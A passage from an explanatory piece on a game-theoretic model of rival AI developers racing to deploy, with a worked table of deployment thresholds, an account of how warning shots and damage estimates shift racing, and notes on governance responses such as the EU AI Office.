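A catastrophe also hits the rival who waited, so the damage term is the same in both lines and cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Each player therefore prefers to lead once V exceeds I/π. A developer without rivals would wait until its own payoff was positive, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where both rivals race although they expect a loss.

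Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8 and a warning shot convinces everyone that the damage would be 200 instead of 100.

| Smallest prize for which a developer deploys | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with no rival | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Two rivals | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Two rivals who each think the other's system is less safe (0.75) | 6.25 | 0 |

Greater fear makes a lone developer more careful but does not change the behavior of two rival developers. If each rival trusts its own safety work more than the other's, however, greater fear makes both deploy sooner, because each wants to prevent the other from deploying first.

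The result depends on what people learn from the disaster. Tan assumes that they revise their estimate of the damage, but an accident could also convince them that their systems are less safe than they thought. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the rivals' threshold rises from 12.5 to 20. So a warning shot could slow the race in Tan's model, although the lone developer's threshold rises much further, from 37.5 to 120. The winner-takes-all assumption also matters, because the race disappears if the rivals share the prize equally. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals who have not yet started racing can keep to an agreement if the expected damage exceeds the advantage of being first.

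Tan accepts that a disaster would help if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. So the model is mainly about whether rivals would restrain themselves, which is a separate question from whether a disaster would produce regulation.

The Exxon Valdez case suggests that spillovers might help the governance of general-purpose AI if a workable proposal already exists. The AI incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of this idea. The EU already had a law, and the AI Office sent developers formal questions within weeks, although it may have planned them before the incidents. In the United States, the Senate's talks on catastrophic risks stalled.
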